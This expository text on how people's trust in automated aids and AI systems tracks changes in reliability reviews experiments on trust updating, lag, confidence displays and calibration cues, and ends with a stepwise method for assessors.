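Lag is the delay between a change in reliability and the resulting change in trust. A convenient measure is the number of trials before trust has moved halfway to its new level. The assessor should estimate lag for each person, because an average can mislead. If ten people each lose trust suddenly but on different trials, their average trust will fall gradually.

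A simple rule describes how trust might change after each outcome:

*new trust = old trust + rate × surprise*

The surprise is the outcome (100 for a success, 0 for a failure) minus the old trust. If two users start with 80% trust in an aid, a success produces a surprise of 20 points for each. Trust then rises by 2 points for a user who updates at a rate of 0.1 and by 10 points for one who updates at a rate of 0.5.

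| Trial | Outcome | Trust at rate 0.1 (%) | Trust at rate 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | Success | 82 | 90 |
| 2 | Failure | 74 | 45 |
| 3 | Failure | 66 | 23 |
| 4 | Success | 70 | 61 |
| 5 | Failure | 63 | 31 |

On average, each trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between trust and capability, so after *n* trials

*remaining share of the gap = (1 − rate)ⁿ*

About half the gap remains after 7 trials at a rate of 0.1, after one trial at 0.5, and after 34 trials at 0.02.

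Lee and See describe a similar pattern in continuous time. They cite an analysis of Lee and Moray's process-control experiments in which a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately and a smaller effect that faded over time. The speed of this response is the "time constant" of trust, which they equate with temporal specificity. The equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

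People with the same average updating rate can revise their trust in different ways. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates whether people's reported beliefs change from how much they change. Someone who ignores four outcomes in five and updates at a rate of 0.5 after the fifth has an average rate of 0.1, the same as someone who updates at a rate of 0.1 after every outcome. An assessor should therefore report how often ratings change as well as the average change. Ratings may also stay the same because users round their answers or leave the slider where it was.

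The rule assumes that users see the outcomes, but they often don't. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with language models, people relied more on the helpful model than the unhelpful one only when they learned the correct answers. Reliance can also determine which outcomes users see. As Lee and See point out, an operator who switches a pump to manual control can no longer watch the automatic controller work, so trust may stay low after the controller improves. A display that marks possible targets avoids this problem because users can see whether it is right without relying on it. An assessor should record which outcomes each user saw, because users can't learn from outcomes they didn't see.

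### How far trust moves after one success or failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every outcome. Their 75 participants studied pictures and later, in each of 40 trials, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose a picture, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

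| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Mean change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell by 5.0 points when bad advice led people to abandon a right answer, but by 3.7 points when they kept their answer. The advice was equally wrong in both cases, so people's estimates of the aid's capability should have fallen by the same amount. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

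They also emphasise that failures changed trust more than successes did. The updating rule produces this pattern even when failures and successes get equal weight, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people give failures too much weight, as is often assumed. Someone with 73% trust is 73 points from the outcome after a failure (0) and 27 points from it after a success (100). At any fixed updating rate, the fall will therefore be 2.7 times as large as the rise. In the table, the average fall is 4.3 points and the average rise is 1.6, also a ratio of about 2.7. Trust at the end of the session averaged about 71 across the three groups, so a user who weighted failures and successes equally would show most of the imbalance.

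These averages imply a rate of about 0.06. At that rate, trust would take about 12 trials to move halfway to a new level. This estimate is rough because the aid's reliability never changed during a session, and people may respond differently when it does.

### Reliability that rises or falls during a session

Rittenberg and colleagues varied the aid's reliability in steps of 10 percentage points between 50% and 100%. The 98 people in their first experiment completed six blocks of 50 trials and rated their trust every ten trials. Reliability rose from block to block for 53 of them and fell for the other 45. The researchers told everyone that the aid's accuracy might vary from place to place, but gave no feedback on whether its answers were right.

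Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid became less reliable, trust stayed up at first and then declined, as one would expect if people respond with a lag. In the group whose aid became more reliable, trust declined steadily and did not recover even during the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. Trust therefore depended on the order in which people met the levels of reliability as well as on the levels themselves. Lee and See call one such effect hysteresis, a delayed response that depends on the direction of change.

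The lack of feedback is a more likely explanation for the rising group's result than slow updating. At a rate of 0.06, people would have closed about 95% of each 10-point gap by the end of a 50-trial block, so slow updating can't explain the result. Without feedback, people could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them, and the images were hard to judge, with blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone would agree with a 50%-accurate aid on half of all trials and with a perfect aid on 65%. A 50-point improvement in the aid would therefore look like a 15-point one, and a perfect aid would seem wrong about a third of the time.

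A second experiment shows that this is not the whole explanation. Another 49 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block and then stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and levelled off, again without feedback. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that a poor start can permanently damage trust and that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people begin to use it. However, the researchers recruited this group separately, and during the first block it trusted its 70% aid *less* than the earlier group had trusted its 50% aid. Something other than reliability must have affected the early ratings, so the 70% threshold needs a test that randomly assigns people to aids with different starting reliability.

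Assessors should test whether trust follows both declines and improvements in an aid, because a group that notices when the aid gets worse may not notice when it gets better.

### Why a faster response is not always better

A failure does not necessarily mean that an aid's capability has changed. An aid that is always 80% reliable will fail in about one trial in five, sometimes twice in a row. If a user's trust drops after each failure and recovers after each success, it is changing because of chance. So even if Lee and See's definition of temporal specificity is taken to suggest that trust should respond as quickly as possible to every fluctuation in capability, it does not follow that trust should respond to every failure.

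Under the updating rule, the long-run spread of trust around a constant capability *c* is

*spread = √[rate × c(1 − c) / (2 − rate)]*

For the 80% aid, this is 9 points at a rate of 0.1 and 23 points at a rate of 0.5. The faster user's trust is right on average but usually too high or too low for the next piece of advice.

Some people's trust swings widely. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people check drone photographs for intruders while doing a tracking task. An automated detector helped them through 100 trials. It was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the group, and its errors came in random order. After each trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right, then rated their trust.

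Chung and Yang modelled each person's trust with two running totals:

*predicted trust = α / (α + β)*

A success adds to α and a failure adds to β, by amounts fitted to each person. The researchers then grouped people by their average level of trust and by how far their ratings differed from the model's predictions.

- 91 were "Bayesian decision makers", with fairly high trust that stayed close to the model's predictions (a typical error of 6 points).
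- 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low.
- 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely and departed from the predictions by a typical 24 points.

The detector's reliability was constant, so the oscillators' swings in trust could not have reflected real changes in it. An assessor who judged temporal specificity only by how much trust changed would have rated them highest. Their unstable trust did not seem to hurt their performance, since they averaged 1,087 points out of 1,500, against 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers averaged 963, mainly because they checked the photographs more often and neglected the tracking task.

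Being a Bayesian decision maker is not evidence of good temporal specificity. With that group's average starting totals, the first failure would lower trust by only about a third of a point. Such stability is appropriate for a detector whose reliability never changes, but the experiment could not show whether these people would have noticed a real decline. Group membership is also hard to predict from personal characteristics. Chung and Yang's predictions were 70% accurate, no better than guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker.

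Running totals respond too slowly when a system's capability changes after long experience. Suppose a user starts with α and β both equal to 1, then adds 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure. After 1,000 successes in a row, trust is 99.9%, and ten consecutive failures would lower it only to 98.9%. Such a small drop is reasonable if the system can't have changed, but dangerous if it may have, for example because a cable came loose.

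The best rate therefore depends on how often capability changes. The patrol boat's aid, averaged over its two functions, succeeds 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. A hypothetical user sees every outcome and updates a single level of trust, but doesn't know that fog matters. The next table shows this user's typical error (the square root of the mean squared gap) if the weather changes at regular intervals.

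| Weather changes every | Rate 0.02 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 16 points | 18 points | 26 points |
| 100 cases | 14 points | 12 points | 24 points |
| 1,000 cases | 6 points | 10 points | 23 points |

The slowest rate is best when the weather changes every 1,000 cases, and the middle rate is best when it changes every 100. When it changes every 10 cases, all three users do worse than someone who keeps trust fixed at 75% and is always off by 15 points, because the fog has often lifted by the time they learn that the aid is performing poorly. User B, who lowers trust as soon as fog appears, is off by 10 points however often the weather changes.

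### The contrast between clear weather and fog

User B's advantage comes from knowing how a situation affects the aid. To measure this knowledge, an assessor compares the change in trust between two situations with the change in capability:

*contrast index = (trust in clear weather − trust in fog) / (capability in clear weather − capability in fog)*

As with the index of functional specificity, 1 is ideal and 0 means that trust doesn't change. The figures below are averages over detection and routing.

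| | Clear weather (%) | Fog (%) | Fall (points) | Contrast index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid's capability** | 90 | 60 | 30 | |
| User A's trust | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| User B's trust | 80 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| User C's trust | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| User D's trust | 83 | 77 | 6 | 0.2 |
| User E's trust | 85 | 25 | 60 | 2 |

User C knows exactly how much better detection is than routing but does no better here than User A. User E overreacts to fog and would stop using the aid for detection, even though detection still works 75% of the time. The assessor should also calculate the index for each function, because fog lowers the success rate of detection by 20 points and that of routing by 40.

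The assessor should ask for the second rating after the fog has appeared but before the aid has done anything in it. If users have already seen several failures in fog, their trust may have fallen because of those failures, even if they don't know that fog affects the aid. Likewise, trust should recover when the weather clears, not only after a run of successes.

Asking users about fog in an office interview is easier, but it may overestimate how well they adjust their trust at sea. A crew member may know the right answer when someone mentions fog but not think of it on a busy watch. Including a change that doesn't affect the aid's performance, such as a new patrol area with the same traffic and weather, also helps, because someone who lowers trust there too may distrust anything unfamiliar.

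Automated driving is a natural setting for measuring changes in trust, because the car may signal the driver to take over when it reaches conditions it can't handle. In 2019, researchers at Ulm University in Germany reported two simulator experiments on trust during automated drives. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove itself along a motorway. All of them received two take-over requests, and 16 also experienced a sudden malfunction in which the car pulled over and stopped. The second experiment had no take-over requests during the drive. Some drivers learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction, such as glare from the white side of a lorry, and had a practice drive with a malfunction. Everyone repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a short questionnaire.

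| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust at next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request (31 people) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Malfunction, first experiment (16) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Second take-over request (31) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Malfunction, no explanation (11) | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Malfunction, explained beforehand (12) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Trust dropped after the first take-over request and after unexplained malfunctions, then recovered once the car was driving normally. After the second request, trust was still falling at the last rating. These results fit Lee and See's distinction between temporary (acute) and lasting (chronic) failures. A brief drop in trust is reasonable if the problem has gone away.

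It is harder to say whether the dips were the right size. A take-over request means the car can't drive itself in the current conditions, so trust in its ability to do so should fall close to zero. But the car has also detected its own limit correctly, so the request is no reason to trust it less on an ordinary stretch of motorway. The questionnaire measured trust in the car in general, so a fall of a fraction of a point could be too small for the conditions that led to the request and unnecessary for ordinary motorway driving. An assessor should ask about a particular situation, for example "How much would you trust the car to drive the next kilometre?"

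The result for the explained malfunction is also ambiguous. Those drivers may have understood that the malfunction came from a passing condition, or they may have become less sensitive to malfunctions in general. The groups were also small, and the researchers tested each one for a dip separately, so finding no significant dip in one group is weak evidence that the groups differed.

### Recording trust while people use a chatbot

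Outside the laboratory, capability rarely changes on a schedule, so an assessor has to record trust and capability together during use. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a testbed that does this for a chatbot. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the testbed recorded 144 steps in total. At each step, the software estimated the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1 and classified any large difference as over-trust or under-trust.

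Observers secretly introduced flaws into some of the chatbot's answers. This lowered the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness 25 times, and in 16 of those cases the estimate of the user's trust did not change. Experts in the subject were no more likely than other users to respond.

People may have noticed the chatbot getting worse more often than this suggests, because the trust estimate came mostly from whether they accepted its answer. Acceptance had an effective weight of about 85%, and self-reported ratings made up the rest, so a person who had doubts but still accepted the answer might show little change. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, and then changed according to observers' judgements, so it was not a success rate. Because of this starting value, all 15 sessions began with under-trust, before anyone had used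 the chatbot.

One of the sessions also shows how record-keeping can create a false lag. When an observer introduced a flaw, the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness dropped from 0.73 to 0.49 while the participant's estimated trust stayed at 0.88, so the software recorded a large amount of over-trust. At the next step, trust fell to 0.65. The delay arose because the software updated the trustworthiness estimate before showing the answer and the trust estimate afterwards, so any reaction appeared one step late. Ding and colleagues allowed for this delay when they counted the 16 cases without a change. Anyone keeping such records should note when each user saw each answer and measure lag from that moment.

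### What a questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show

Many researchers measure trust only once, after people have finished using the automation. Suppose an aid is 90% reliable for the first half of a session and 60% reliable for the second half, and three users finish with 75% trust. One has averaged the aid's reliability over the whole session, another is still lowering trust from 90%, and the third has reported 75% from the beginning. The second user might reach the right level with more time, but researchers can't distinguish the three users from their final ratings alone.

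A final rating can also miss a change completely. In the first driving experiment, trust after the seventh overtaking manoeuvre did not differ significantly between drivers who had experienced the malfunction and those who had not. Researchers who measured trust only then would have found no significant effect of the malfunction, although trust had dropped by 0.6 points and recovered.

A difference between groups at the end of an experiment does not show how people adjusted their trust along the way. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, final slider ratings were 57 for the 70% reliable aid and 82 for the 90% reliable aid. Yet people changed their trust by similar amounts after each success or failure with every aid. The groups finished at different levels because the less reliable aids failed more often. The 12-item questionnaire showed a smaller difference, 51 versus 65, so the choice of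 measure also affects how responsive people appear.

Asking users to rate their trust frequently may draw their attention to failures they would otherwise ignore, but an assessor can learn a good deal from only three ratings. The first should come just before conditions change, the second when users can see the change but have not yet seen how the automation performs, and the third after enough outcomes to reveal the new success rate. The difference between the first two measures how users responded to the change in conditions, and the difference between the last two measures what they learned from the automation's performance.

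## Choosing a remedy for the dimension that fails

Lee and See argued that calibration, resolution and specificity can guide design, evaluation and training. The claim about evaluation is the easiest to support, because measuring each dimension distinguishes users who look alike on average. The claim about design and training also requires that users with different failures need different information. To test this directly, researchers would identify the dimension that fails for each user, then give half the users information that matches their failure and the other half information that doesn't. Researchers in the main experiments on the subject instead gave everyone in a group the same information, so they tested the claim only indirectly.

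### Matching the information to the failure

An overall success rate can correct a user's general level of trust, but it doesn't help them distinguish one function, situation or output from another. Lee and See suggested that high functional specificity may require information about each level of detail, such as each function and mode. The same reasoning applies to the other dimensions.

| What the assessor finds | Information to try |
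|---|---|
| Trust is too high or too low by a similar amount everywhere | The overall success rate |
| Trust is the same in functions that differ in capability | The success rate of each function |
| Trust stays the same when conditions change | The success rate in each condition, or a signal when conditions change |
| Trust is the same in right and wrong outputs of one function in one condition | The system's confidence in each output, or a way to check it |

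The next table shows how much the choice of remedy matters for User A, who expects the patrol boat's aid to succeed 75% of the time at every task. We assume that A believes whatever figures the assessor provides and, as before, uses the aid only where A's trust in it exceeds A's own success rate of 60%.

| What user A learns | Trust in detection: clear, fog (%) | Trust in routing: clear, fog (%) | Mean squared gap | A's success rate (%) |
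|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 75, 75 | 75, 75 | 350 | 75 |
| Success rate by function | 85, 85 | 65, 65 | 250 | 75 |
| Success rate by weather | 90, 60 | 90, 60 | 125 | 75 |
| Success rate by function and weather | 95, 75 | 85, 45 | 0 | 78.75 |

The overall figure changes nothing, because A's average trust was already right. Figures by function or by weather reduce the error in A's trust but don't improve A's results. To improve them, A needs to know that the aid does worse than A in one combination, routing in fog, and only the full breakdown shows this.

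User B underestimates the aid by 10 points everywhere, so the right remedy is to tell B the aid's overall reliability, 75%. But B could misuse that figure. If B raises every estimate by 10 points, all four will be correct. If B instead assumes the aid is 75% reliable at everything, B will have the same trust as A and will start using the aid for routing in fog. B's average estimate would then be correct, but B's success rate would fall from 78.75% to 75%.

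None of these figures helps a user tell whether a course proposed in fog is good or bad. Displaying the system's confidence in each output might help, if that confidence is usually higher when the output is right. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on some sets of questions, an AI system's confidence in its right answers overlapped heavily with its confidence in its wrong ones.

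### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of alarms

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), which reports an experiment at the University of Michigan, comes closest to comparing remedies. Sixty people kept a drifting circle on target while looking for a person in drone photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so checking the photographs lowered their tracking score. An automated detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent. It was right 74% of the time in one block of 50 trials and 90% in the other.

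Each participant received one of three kinds of information about the detector:

- The **overall success rate** was 74% or 90%.
- The **predictive values** gave the accuracy of each kind of output. For the less reliable detector, 54% of alarms and 92% of silences were right.
- The **hit and correct rejection rates** gave the detector's response to each kind of photograph. The less reliable detector sounded an alarm for 87% of threats and stayed silent in 69% of cases without one.

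| | Overall success rate | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable detector** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Alarms accepted without checking (%) | 32 | 18 | 33 |
| Silences accepted without checking (%) | 47 | 84 | 38 |
| Total score (out of 15) | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| **More reliable detector** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
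| Alarms accepted without checking (%) | 58 | 48 | 55 |
| Silences accepted without checking (%) | 80 | 91 | 60 |
| Total score (out of 15) | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

With the less reliable detector, people who knew the predictive values accepted silences 66 points more often than alarms. The difference was 15 points for people who knew the overall rate and 5 for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. One would expect this if information about each kind of output makes reliance more specific.

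Hit rates are hard to use because they answer a different question from the one the user faces. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

*(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16*

An officer who took "95%" to be the accuracy of an alarm would overtrust it by 79 points.

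Du and colleagues measured trust in the detector as a whole, not in alarms and silences separately, so the evidence of specificity comes from behaviour alone. Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, but it rose with the detector's reliability, which is evidence of some resolution between blocks. Giving people the predictive values did not produce a significantly better total score than giving them the overall rate. No group worked without any information, so we can't tell how much either kind of information helped.

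Telling people a system's overall accuracy does not ensure that they benefit from a good system. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time, but they got only 49.8% of questions right after seeing its answers. Unless the questions were unusually hard for the system, they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. Participants who were more confident in their initial answers were less likely to switch, so part of the problem may have been misplaced confidence in themselves, which the system's accuracy figure does not address.

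### Confidence in each output

Research on aircraft icing gave designers an early reason to show an aid's confidence case by case. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches, with or without an aid for handling ice. Accurate advice helped the pilots who had it, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than pilots who had no aid. Pilots need to know when the advice is likely to be wrong, which the aid's average accuracy does not show.

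In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether a continually updated display of a decision aid's confidence would help pilots deal with icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half saw the display, while the others knew only the aid's overall reliability. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the other pilots had been given the overall figure.

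The accuracy estimates are evidence of better calibration. The stalls and reversals are outcomes and behaviour, so they only suggest that the pilots' trust rose and fell with the aid's capability. Many pilots also used the display crudely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

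Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people how confident an automated aid was. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time).

| | Right advice accepted (%) | Wrong advice rejected (%) |
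|---|---|---|
| Students who saw no confidence | 88 | 73 |
| Students who saw confidence | 89 | 72 |
| When the aid was somewhat confident | 87 | 74 |
| When the aid was highly confident | 91 | 64 |

The students agreed with the aid more often when its confidence was high, whether it was right or wrong. They became no better at telling right advice from wrong, even though the confidence signal was reasonably informative, with an AUC of 0.70.

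The likely reason is that the students could already judge the advice well. They had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time when practicing without any aid. Under the standard model of signal detection, a person with their ability to tell right advice from wrong would get 87.3% of missions right by making the best use of the aid's overall reliability, and 88.8% by also making the best use of its confidence. Displaying the aid's confidence could therefore have added at most about 1.5 percentage points. A confidence display helps more when users cannot easily check the output, as may have been true of the icing pilots.

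This calculation also shows why rejecting all low-confidence advice is a mistake. The "somewhat confident" recommendations were right 60% of the time, so a student who always rejected them would have been right in only 40% of those missions.

Tatasciore and colleagues measured resolution in the students' reliance but not in their trust, because the students completed the trust questionnaire only once after each block of 100 missions. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, also recorded behaviour. Their 41 students looked for targets in radar images with an aid that displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present. When the images were clear, the students reported a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of cases, close to the displayed figures. False alarms also rose with the displayed confidence, from 26% at the lowest level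 to 63% at the highest. Such a rise is normal when people act on a probability, but it means that their agreement with the display is not evidence that they can spot its errors.

When the images were poor, students also followed an aid described as an "expert" more often than one described as a "novice" that displayed the same confidence (50% or 75%). A flattering description thus increases reliance without helping users decide when to rely on the aid. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions similarly depended more on how certain the AI system appeared than on whether its advice was correct.

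Practice with feedback can make a confidence display more useful, as it did in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment. But those participants had no other evidence, which gave them an unusually strong reason to learn from the display. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, displayed confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer.

### Graded alarms at different levels of reliability

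A likelihood alarm shows confidence in a few grades instead of as a number. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary one in a simulated subway checkpoint. The ordinary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and the likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Eighteen graduate students used both alarms, six at each reliability level (70%, 80% and 90%).

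Zhou used d′ to measure how well the students separated dangerous bags from safe ones. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and higher values mean greater accuracy. With the ordinary alarm, d′ rose steadily with reliability. With the graded alarm, it peaked at 80% reliability and fell to 1.87 at 90%, although the alarm alone would have scored 2.56. The difference between the two alarms was significant only at 90%, where the students did better with the ordinary one.

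In principle, the extra grades cannot make performance worse, because a user can treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". But they can add little to a very reliable aid. At 90% reliability, only 16 of every 100 images received one of the two uncertain messages, compared with 64 at 70%. The extra messages may have led students to second-guess an aid that was better than they were, but the evidence for this comes from six people. The apparent fall in d′ from 80% to 90% reliability is a comparison between two different groups of six, and d′ did not vary significantly with reliability under the graded alarm.

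The students rated their trust once after each block of 100 images, so Zhou measured their general trust in each type of alarm and only assumed that they trusted "Danger" and "Warning" differently. Knowing whether they did would help explain the poor result, since they might have ignored the grades or given them too much weight.

### Cues that appear when reliance seems wrong

People can overlook information that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a system that intervened only when a person seemed to rely too much on automation. Participants inspected roads for potholes, either with a drone's automatic inspection or by looking at each image themselves. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. A reliability indicator showed the change to all participants.

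The software treated a person as over-trusting if they repeatedly chose automatic inspection during the storm, when people could do better by hand. Four groups then received a cue, either a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received none. The analysis covered the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time, out of 194 who started.

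Without cues, people inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. The written message had the largest effect, raising the rate from 17% to 63%. During the storm, that group got 72% of inspections right, compared with 60% for the group without cues. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but it is about as large as the extra manual inspections should produce, since people who inspected by hand were right nearly 90% of the time.

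A second experiment, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), tested whether people would also return to the automation when it improved. Seventy participants inspected eight checkpoints in each of three weather periods. The written message now appeared when participants trusted the automation too little as well as when they trusted it too much.

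| Weather | Cues | Inspected by hand in each spell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23, 28, 26 |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19, 50, 22 |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46, 32, 63 |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45, 22, 71 |

With cues, people adjusted in both directions. The third row shows that some people also learned without cues, since manual inspection rose significantly in the second storm.

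These results are good evidence that reliance can follow changes in capability more closely. That trust did so too is an assumption, because Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from the choice between automatic and manual inspection. Someone who reads that a choice might not be a good idea may switch without changing their opinion of the drone. An assessor could test this by asking people to estimate the drone's accuracy before and after the cue, and by removing the cues in a later storm to see whether people still adjust.

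The method also requires the software to detect when the automation is doing worse than its user would. The researchers had this information because they controlled the weather. In practice, this is possible where a system can detect its own limits, as the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver did when it lost its signal. The main advantage over a constant display is a lower workload because, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out, users don't have to keep monitoring the information.

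### Telling users about a system's limitations

Many organisations explain a system's weaknesses before people start to use it. The skin lesion study by Ventura and colleagues tested several versions of this kind of introduction. One group saw no examples, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

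The kind of example made no detectable difference. Explaining the limitation affected ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but it did not affect the general trust questionnaire after the researchers allowed for differences between participants. On average, the introduction accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap between trust and the benchmarks, far less than the particular cases people saw.

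The researchers measured calibration, not whether the explanation helped people identify bad predictions. There is little reason to expect that it did, because participants learned that the classifier could be fragile but not which of their 15 cases were affected. Their calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never found out which predictions were right.

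Explanations can also leave users feeling better informed without helping them. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people correct a program that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. The program marked its errors with a yellow border for low confidence. Half the participants saw errors on pictures of cats and dogs, and the rest saw errors on pictures of other animals that the program had never learned to classify. The second group reported understanding the program better but corrected fewer errors. An assessor who asked only whether people understood the system would have preferred the design with worse results.

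### When a remedy improves one dimension and harms another

A general warning is the most obvious example. Suppose an instructor worries about routing in fog and reminds user C that the aid makes mistakes, and C's trust in the aid falls by 10 points for everything. C's trust in routing is now 55%, so C stops using the aid for it. C's success rate at routing rises by 15 points in fog, where C does better alone, but falls by 25 points in clear weather, where the aid does better. C's overall success rate drops from 75% to 72.5%, and C's average trust, which was perfectly calibrated, is now 10 points too low. A warning specifically about routing in fog would have brought the improvement in fog without the loss in clear weather.

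Greater transparency can have the opposite side effect. Tatasciore and colleagues also varied how much of the aid's reasoning the students could see. When they saw more of it, they accepted about 91% of right advice instead of 86% and got better overall at telling right advice from wrong. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice, and they trusted the aid more even though its reliability was the same. That increase in trust is helpful if trust was too low before and harmful if it was already too high.

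Remedies for specificity can also fall short. Accuracy feedback did not fully restore people's reliance on the good drones, and even with separate voices, people trusted the smart home's reliable rooms far too little.

### An order of work for the assessor

1. **Measure by function and condition.** Score the automation separately in each combination, and ask users to estimate its success rate in each. Record what they do as well, because some remedies change reliance without changing trust.
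2. **Find the dimension that fails.** Look first at combinations where trust and capability fall on opposite sides of the user's own success rate, since those errors lead to wrong choices. Then check whether the same error occurs everywhere, in one function, in one condition or only in individual outputs.
3. **Choose the information.** Give the least detailed information that would correct the error. Before displaying confidence, check on past cases that it separates right outputs from wrong ones, and that users have something better to do when it is low. The format may need a trial of its own, because *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of the research, found no direct comparisons between confidence expressed in words and in numbers.
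4. **Measure again.** Repeat every measurement, including those for functions and conditions that were not a problem, and compare the results with a group that did not receive the remedy. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* is a useful model because it scored both calibration and resolution. It did so for people's judgements of weather hazards rather than their trust, and found that both improved as the forecasting tool became more accurate, although people remained less well calibrated than the tool.
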